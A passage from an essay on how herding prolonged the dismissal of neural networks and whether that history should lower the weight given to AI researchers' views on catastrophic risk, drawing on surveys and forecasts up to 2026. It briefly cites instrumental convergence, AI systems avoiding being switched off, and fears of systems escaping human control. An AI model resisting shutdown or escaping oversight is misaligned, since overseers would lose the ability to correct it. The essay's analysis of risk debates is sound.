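A doubter could instead point out that researchers had failed to train a second layer. This was a good reason for doubt in 1969, but it was based on a few groups' work over a few years, so it needed checking from time to time. American AI departments mostly stopped checking, and so overlooked Werbos's thesis.

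During the second dismissal, neural networks were already doing useful work. According to Cade Metz, whom Understanding AI quotes, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States. One reader of the article, who had spent over thirty years in areas related to symbolic AI, admitted never having thought networks could do "anything beyond character recognition". That reader had evidently heard of the success but treated it as an exception.

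Researchers had some reason to dismiss neural networks, which had done badly on larger and more complex images, including the photographs in Caltech-101. But the networks' success on NORB's images of toys should have made people ask how they would do with a large set of photographs. Fei-Fei Li recalled in her memoir that when the Toronto team entered her contest in 2012, most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". This suggests that they were relying more on its old reputation than on recent results.

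### Why the quick reversal doesn't settle the question

A cascade can break easily. Suppose everyone in the worked example is rejecting networks, and a laboratory then publishes a test that favours networks but is no more reliable than anyone's private test. The chance that rejection is right falls from 75 to 57 percent. A researcher whose own test favoured networks now has enough reason to adopt them, so researchers start acting on their private evidence again.

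The ImageNet result was so strong that people who had weighed the evidence carefully could have switched as fast as people who had followed the herd. As a made-up example, suppose a vision researcher put the odds at 10 to 1 against networks being the better method for photographs, and a lead as large as AlexNet's was a hundred times more likely if they were better. After seeing the result, the researcher should put the odds at 10 to 1 in favour.

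The results that failed to change people's minds are more informative. If vision researchers had been in a fragile cascade, the NORB result of 2004 or the traffic-sign contest of 2011 should have broken it. Most of them kept their methods, probably because they had their own evidence from photographs. After AlexNet, Malik's group tried networks on another task before drawing a general conclusion. Many who switched in 2013 and 2014 may have been following colleagues like Malik, which could also have been herding, though towards the right answer.

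Public tests make a wrong cascade less likely to last. Bikhchandani and colleagues modeled a line of a thousand people whose private tests are right 75 percent of the time. Without any public results, the line ends in the right cascade 81 percent of the time. One public result on average raises this to 86 percent, and ten raise it to 98 percent. The ImageNet contest produced new public results every year. In the 1960s and 1970s, networks and symbolic programs did not compete on a shared dataset, and Koch and Peterson say the field turned to such benchmarks in the late 1980s. The lack of shared tests may be one reason the first dismissal lasted longer.

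### Wrong beliefs and badly divided effort

Nilsson told Olazaran that when he left neural networks, he still expected them to have "some use at some future time" but thought his group had taken them about as far as it could. He may have been right about this and right to leave, but it was still a problem for the field that almost nobody in American AI took over from him.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community should often keep some people on a less promising method. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two methods, of which at most one can succeed. With $n$ people working on them, their chances of success are

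$$P_A(n) = 0.6\,(1 - e^{-n/20}), \qquad P_B(n) = 0.2\,(1 - e^{-n/20}).$$

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two methods to work on. Method A looks three times as promising as method B, but each additional researcher adds less than the one before. If all 100 work on A, the field has a 60 percent chance of success. If 39 of them work on B instead, the chance rises to 74 percent. Putting everyone on A can therefore be a mistake even when everyone agrees that it is the better bet.

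Kitcher also argued that ambition can help. In this example, if the people who work on a successful method share the credit equally, some will choose the less crowded method. The researchers settle at 85 on A and 15 on B, which gives the field a 70 percent chance of success. Suppose, however, that reviewers are biased and work on B earns only half the credit it deserves. Even the first person to choose B would then expect less credit than by joining the other 99 on A, so nobody chooses it. With these numbers, a moderate bias is enough to eliminate a minority approach, even if no reviewer wants that.

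Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, showed with computer simulations that a field can abandon the better method even if everyone shares all their results. In his model, each scientist uses whichever method looks better so far. An unlucky run of early results can make everybody drop the better method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Groups whose members see only some of one another's results take longer to agree but are more often right. Stubborn researchers can have a similar effect. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found in simulations that limited communication helps mainly when the better method is hard to identify, such as when the difference is small and data are scarce.

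Zollman's model fits the first dismissal better than a pure cascade. The people who built neural networks in the 1960s had real results, though mostly bad, and once they left, American AI produced few new results. Researchers outside American AI departments, such as Fukushima, Amari and Kohonen, kept working on neural networks. Bikhchandani and colleagues likewise suggest that it may be better for society to have separate groups that only later compare their conclusions.

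It would be unfair to blame individual researchers for this division of effort. A doctoral student in 1975 had only one career, and symbolic AI was the sensible choice. But ARPA, which paid for most of the field, could have funded a few neural network groups at little cost, even if its managers thought the groups would probably fail.

Neural networks may now be crowding out other methods. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning grew at the expense of other lines of research. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which may turn out better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

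### Would more researchers have brought deep learning earlier?

If more researchers had worked on the training problem, they would probably have found backpropagation sooner. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each group had a 5 percent chance of solving the problem in any year. One group would take 20 years on average, but with ten independent groups, the first solution would come in about two and a half years on average.

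However, the groups would not have been fully independent. Liu was puzzled that nobody in the first wave developed backpropagation, and he thinks the most likely reason is bad luck. But he also suggests possible reasons that involve beliefs most of the field shared, such as that real neurons only switch on or off and that hill-climbing would get stuck. Ten groups with the same wrong belief would have gained less than this calculation suggests, though a larger field might still have attracted more people like Werbos, who didn't share that belief.

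Computing power was less of an obstacle to small networks than people often assume. Training LeCun's 1989 digit reader involved processing about 29 billion connections, or about 170 billion arithmetic operations at roughly six per connection. The Control Data 6600, the fastest computer of 1964, could do up to three million operations a second, so it would have needed about 16 hours at full speed and perhaps several days at a realistic speed. The machine cost millions of dollars, far more than the Office of Naval Research could give Rosenblatt, and someone would have had to scan thousands of digits. But a well-funded laboratory that knew the method could have built a working digit reader around 1970, almost twenty years before LeCun's.

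By contrast, even a thousand workstations like the one LeCun used in 1989, working together perfectly, would have needed 19 years to train AlexNet. Speech recognition also required too much computation. The seven-layer network that did so well on Switchboard had about 45 million weights. Speech recognisers usually divide each second of sound into 100 frames, so 309 hours of recordings contain about 111 million frames. A single pass through them would have taken one of these workstations about 1,400 years, and training requires several passes.

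By the mid-2000s, researchers could have obtained the necessary speed. Hooker cites work from 2004 to 2006 in which researchers ran neural networks on graphics processors. In November 2006, Nvidia began selling a card with a quarter of the memory and a little over a fifth of the peak speed of each card the Toronto group used. Eight would have matched the memory of Toronto's two cards and nearly matched their peak speed, although moving data between eight cards would have slowed training.

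By then the bigger problem was data. Li's team needed about two years to label ImageNet through Mechanical Turk, which Amazon had opened in 2005. If researchers had expected networks to improve with more examples, they could have started labeling that year and had a similar dataset by 2007 or 2008. On this estimate, more researchers working on neural networks could have brought the ImageNet result forward by four or five years.

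The estimate assumes that hardware would have progressed at the same pace, but a larger field might have sped it up. According to Understanding AI, downloads of Nvidia's CUDA software peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years because few people had a use for it. Thousands of neural network researchers would have been eager customers, though their demand could hardly have matched that of video gamers, who had paid for most of the development of Nvidia's graphics chips.

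## What the case says about machine-learning opinion on AI risk

People who warned of catastrophe from AI used to face the objection that few machine-learning experts agreed with them. One reply draws on the history of neural networks:

1. The field misjudged neural networks for decades.
2. It did so partly through herding.
3. Its researchers form their opinions on AI risk in the same way.
4. Those opinions therefore deserve less weight than the researchers' expertise would suggest.

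The historical record mostly supports this argument's account of neural networks, although herding prolonged the two dismissals and did not start them. The claim about how researchers form opinions on AI risk needs separate evidence, since people can copy one another on one question and think hard about the next. If researchers' opinions should count for less, it is also unclear whose should count for more, since outsiders such as Yudkowsky had doubted neural networks too.

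### The people have changed

The field's membership has changed too much for the argument to treat it as one person who made a mistake and may repeat it. AI's main interest group had 3,500 members in 1978. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) identified 165,226 people who had written AI-related articles for a single online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. Few of them can have reviewed a paper for NIPS in 2005. Most presumably work with neural networks, so they are closer to being successors to the researchers who were right about them.

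The institutions have changed less. Researchers still depend on anonymous reviewers and a few rich funders, and doctoral students still do better if they pick a popular subject. A field organised like this could go wrong again for a long time. That is a weaker claim than that these particular people have shown poor judgement, and it also applies to many other sciences.

### What researchers think now

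In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and about a tenth answered. The newest result comes from *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026), which reported on a survey about the most advanced AI models, known as frontier AI.

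| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | How do AI's risks and benefits compare? | 87% think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, 9% think the risks are greater |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, misinformation 8.8%, jobs 7.1%, alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3% |
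| Field, published February 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agree |
| Sandle, reported November 2026 | Should frontier AI development slow down or stop? | More than half in favour |

O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3 percent figure as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy. The question doesn't fully support that reading, because it asked for a single worry and so missed everyone who ranked extinction second. The researchers who coded the answers also counted fears about losing control of AI separately, and the "malicious use" category could cover anything from fraud to an engineered pandemic.

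Majority support for slowing down doesn't mean that a majority expects catastrophe, since some people might want a slower pace because they worry about jobs or election fraud. The questions and samples also differ, so the table can't show how far opinion moved between 2024 and 2026, though AI itself changed a lot in that time.

The results of all these surveys also depend on who chooses to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses from only about 4 percent of the people they invited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an extreme case of self-selection, an audience at Harvard that came to hear about extinction from AI. Before the event, the median listener put the chance of extinction from AI at 40 to 60 percent.

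In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI risk, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. They were answering the version of the question that the Harvard organisers later adapted. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very large numbers.

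Many people disliked that survey. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of its framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues object that it treated researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge of the future. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by pointing out that three of its four question wordings produced a median of 5 percent and the fourth a median of 10 percent.

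Different wordings produced similar answers, so the number wasn't an accident of phrasing, but respondents may still not have thought about it much. A 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people now alive. Anyone who took that figure seriously would have a strong reason to name extinction as their main worry, but a year later only 3 percent of a similar group did. The rest named something else or didn't name a main worry. Perhaps many of them worry more about harms they can already see. Others may have used 5 percent to mean little more than that extinction couldn't be ruled out.

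### Whether this is still a dismissal

Textbooks in the 1970s left out neural networks, but researchers today don't ignore AI risk in that way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow frontier AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown now.

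That September, Paul Christiano of Anthropic warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Leading AI pioneers backed his warning, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

People who sign statements are even more self-selected than people who answer surveys, so none of this shows what a typical researcher believes. But it does show that the field is divided, which makes the argument from neural networks less useful than it would have been around 2010, when most experts thought dangerous AI was too far off to worry about. The argument is now also a reason to discount the opinions of researchers who are worried.

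Suppose a reader's own estimate of the risk is $o$, the experts' estimate is $e$, and the reader gives the experts a weight of $w$ between 0 and 1. A simple way to combine the two is

$$\text{estimate} = w\,e + (1-w)\,o.$$

Giving experts less weight always moves a reader's combined estimate towards what the reader already thought. For a reader whose own estimate is 30 percent, cutting the experts' weight from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the combined estimate from 10 to 20 percent if the experts say 5 percent, and lowers it from 46 to 38 percent if they say 50 percent. Someone who cites the neural network story against sceptical researchers and then cites Christiano's warning as expert testimony is discounting expert opinion on one side only.

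### How researchers come to their views

The best evidence that some opinions on risk are second-hand comes from Field, who asked experts about basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. They resemble the later doubters of neural networks, many of whom had never trained one.

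The comparison is imperfect because training a network produces evidence about networks, whereas knowing the term "instrumental convergence" mostly shows that someone has read work by people who take the risk seriously. People who are already worried read more of that work. A researcher could also have thought carefully about whether AI systems would resist being switched off without ever meeting the term. Field's result, from roughly 110 respondents, is a reason to look further.

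O'Donovan and colleagues needed 51 categories to sort researchers' main worries, and the most common category accounted for barely a tenth of the answers. This variety fits poorly with herding, since answers should have been more alike if everyone were copying the people before them. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 40.9 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2 percent of the public.

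Researchers could also herd towards worry. A public list of signatures could start a cascade, since it shows names but not private evidence. But employees of frontier companies work with models that outsiders haven't seen. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to "establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. If many researchers privately held the same view and each thought the others didn't, a joint statement would reveal the private opinions that a cascade hides.

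### Three pioneers who disagree

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all defended neural networks when most of their colleagues had lost interest, but they disagree widely about AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of catastrophe as 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, 20 percent for Bengio and less than 0.01 percent for LeCun. So even if having been right about neural networks makes them better judges of AI risk, trusting them doesn't lead to a single answer.

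Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were all right about neural networks, so that record can't show whose opinion on AI risk is correct. If each is right about such questions 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, then Hinton's and LeCun's opposing opinions cancel out, and Bengio's raises the probability that his side is right from 50 to 70 percent. Even that figure is generous, because the three have worked together on and off since the 1980s and their opinions are hardly independent.

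*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 essay, begins with a friend of its author who came to take AI risk seriously because Hinton did. The author thinks the friend's view changed too much. The essay ranks the three pioneers above most other sources because they backed neural networks early and were right, but it argues that nobody is an expert on AI risk in the way that physicists were experts on the atomic bomb. None of the three foresaw how fast AI would advance in the years just before the essay.

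The essay also argues that the pioneers were right partly by luck. They chose neural networks because brains are made of neurons, but the author thinks networks work mainly because they represent things as long lists of numbers, and that their resemblance to brains matters little. A reader objected that the pioneers copied the brain because of what it can do, and that its abilities may well come from the same kind of representation. This is a good objection, but someone can pick the right method without understanding why it works, and forecasting catastrophe seems to require more understanding than picking a method does.

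The reasons Hinton, LeCun and Bengio give are more useful than their records, because anyone can examine those reasons without deciding which of the three is the wisest. According to a comment under the essay, Hinton began to worry about superintelligence while working on a learning method modelled more closely on the brain, when he concluded that backpropagation was better than anything the brain could be doing. LeCun has argued that today's language models understand too little about the physical world, and that engineers will be able to build safeguards into whatever replaces them. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* that, given the evidence, the next step is now up to policymakers.

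Hinton's record as a forecaster is also mixed. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Networks did become good at reading images, as he predicted, but he was wrong about how that would affect the profession. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has admitted the mistake.

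### Winners are easy to remember

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are famous because their minority view won. Suppose researchers dismiss 100 unpopular approaches and are right about 95 of them. The five approaches that succeed lead to prizes and memoirs, and hardly anyone writes a history of the other 95. A historian who knew only the famous cases would think experts were nearly always wrong to dismiss an approach, when in this example they were wrong 5 percent of the time.

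The long dismissal of neural networks shows that a capable field can be wrong for decades, but not how often this happens. To estimate the frequency, someone would need a list of dismissed ideas drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* suggests discounting AI researchers whose own methods have fallen far behind deep learning, and names Judea Pearl, who worries about AI risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't. The rule is even-handed, but in 2000 it would have meant discounting Hinton, whose methods were then losing to support vector machines and to the probabilistic networks that Pearl did much to develop.

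### Narayanan and Kapoor's opposite lesson

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), they argue that being proved right made deep learning researchers overconfident. The researchers had heard for years that neural networks couldn't do certain things, and had proved the sceptics wrong. So when they were told that no program can predict crime or job performance well, they dismissed this as another uninformed objection that they would soon refute.

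Narayanan and Kapoor call the story that neural networks were unfairly neglected a source of an "us-versus-them mentality". They also mention the view that low interest in neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s was prudent given the evidence at the time. If that view is right, neural network researchers' grievance is based partly on a misreading of their own past.

They mainly object that researchers assume all problems are alike. A network can learn to recognise cats from many labelled pictures, and more pictures help. But predicting whether a person will commit a crime depends on events that haven't happened yet, and a larger network doesn't change that. They also distinguish the technical barriers that networks had overcome from the social barriers that networks now faced, such as a hospital's low tolerance for errors.

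Parts of the essay have aged badly. Narayanan and Kapoor described deep learning as working well in "a limited set of domains and tasks" and dismissed as hype the idea that AGI was near. AI has since spread to far more tasks than they expected. Their point about social barriers has held up better, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows. They later developed it into a broader thesis, "AI as Normal Technology", in which they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects on society to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

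If being proved right about neural networks has led researchers to overrate what AI can do, they may overrate its dangers as well as its benefits. One way to check is to look at their forecasts.

### Forecasts that were too low

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

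The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

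This is the same kind of error that researchers made about neural networks, and it is evidence against the idea that being proved right made the whole field overconfident. Researchers were wrong, but most of the people who might replace them as advisers were further off. Company leaders came closest to being right, although they had the most money at stake and critics often accused them of hype.

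The record covers only eighteen months, and Todd chose which forecasts to score, including several of his own. AI researchers have also overestimated progress, as Simon did when he expected machines to do any job in an organisation by 1985. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Underestimating AI's abilities isn't the same as underestimating its danger. The chance of catastrophe by some date, say 2040, is roughly the product of two others:

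$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{AI powerful enough}) \times P(\text{catastrophe, given such AI}).$$

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of sufficiently powerful AI by 2040 at 30 percent and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at 10 percent, for an overall chance of 3 percent. If the researcher raises the first estimate to 90 percent because past forecasts were too low, the overall chance becomes 9 percent. The history of neural networks gives no comparable reason to change the 10 percent. Faster progress might raise it by leaving less time for safety work, or powerful AI might lower it by helping people defend themselves.

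The field's mistake about neural networks mainly weakens the argument of people who dismiss AI risk because they think powerful AI is far away. It is much less relevant to LeCun's view that engineers will find ways to control such systems.

### Questions that no benchmark can settle

Computer vision researchers changed their minds about neural networks within about two years of AlexNet, because they could run the same test themselves. Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction this way. If it comes true, it will be too late to learn from it, and a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against it.

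Suppose we think it equally likely that Bengio's 20 percent is right and that the true risk is practically zero. If the 20 percent is spread evenly over a century, the chance of getting through the first ten years safely is $0.8^{1/10}$, or 97.8 percent. Ten quiet years would then lower our confidence in Bengio's figure from 50 percent to only

$$\frac{0.978}{0.978 + 1} \approx 49.4\%.$$

If the whole 20 percent fell within those ten years, which is roughly what people who expect dangerous AI soon believe, our confidence would fall further, to about 44 percent. Even then, an opinion formed by herding could last a long time without any evidence appearing to overturn it.

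Forecasters can get feedback on smaller questions along the way. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd estimated that AI had already reached three hours that April.

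In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert saw a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50 percent by 2030. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order may not count as restricting a first release, since the models were already public, but it suggests that the experts again underestimated how fast events would move.

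Results like these can show who understands how fast AI advances and how governments react. They are less informative about whether a very capable system would escape human control, the point on which Hinton and LeCun disagree.

### Deep learning as a monoculture

Koch and Peterson, whose counts traced the rise of neural networks after 2012, argue that deep learning has itself become an "epistemic monoculture", a field in which nearly everyone uses the same methods and judges them by benchmark scores. If they are right, the former outsiders now hold the position that symbolic AI held in 1975, and too few researchers could be willing to work on a better or safer approach.

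A monoculture would also make surveys less informative. Suppose the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average opinion of $n$ researchers is then only as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 4,260 researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed are worth about ten. Asking a million more would hardly help, because the number can never exceed $1/\rho$.

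It's hard to say whether a shared error would lead researchers to overstate or understate the risk. Researchers who know only deep learning may overrate its power, and so fear it too much. Those whose salaries depend on AI companies may prefer to play down the danger. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that AI research is rapidly becoming privatised. But 77 percent of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so companies had little direct influence over most of them.

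Researchers can use a method without believing that it will do everything. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those members were at least not simply repeating the views of the companies that were spending billions on scaling. But they answered before most of the progress that Todd scored, and similar doubts about how far larger neural networks could go had misled the field before.
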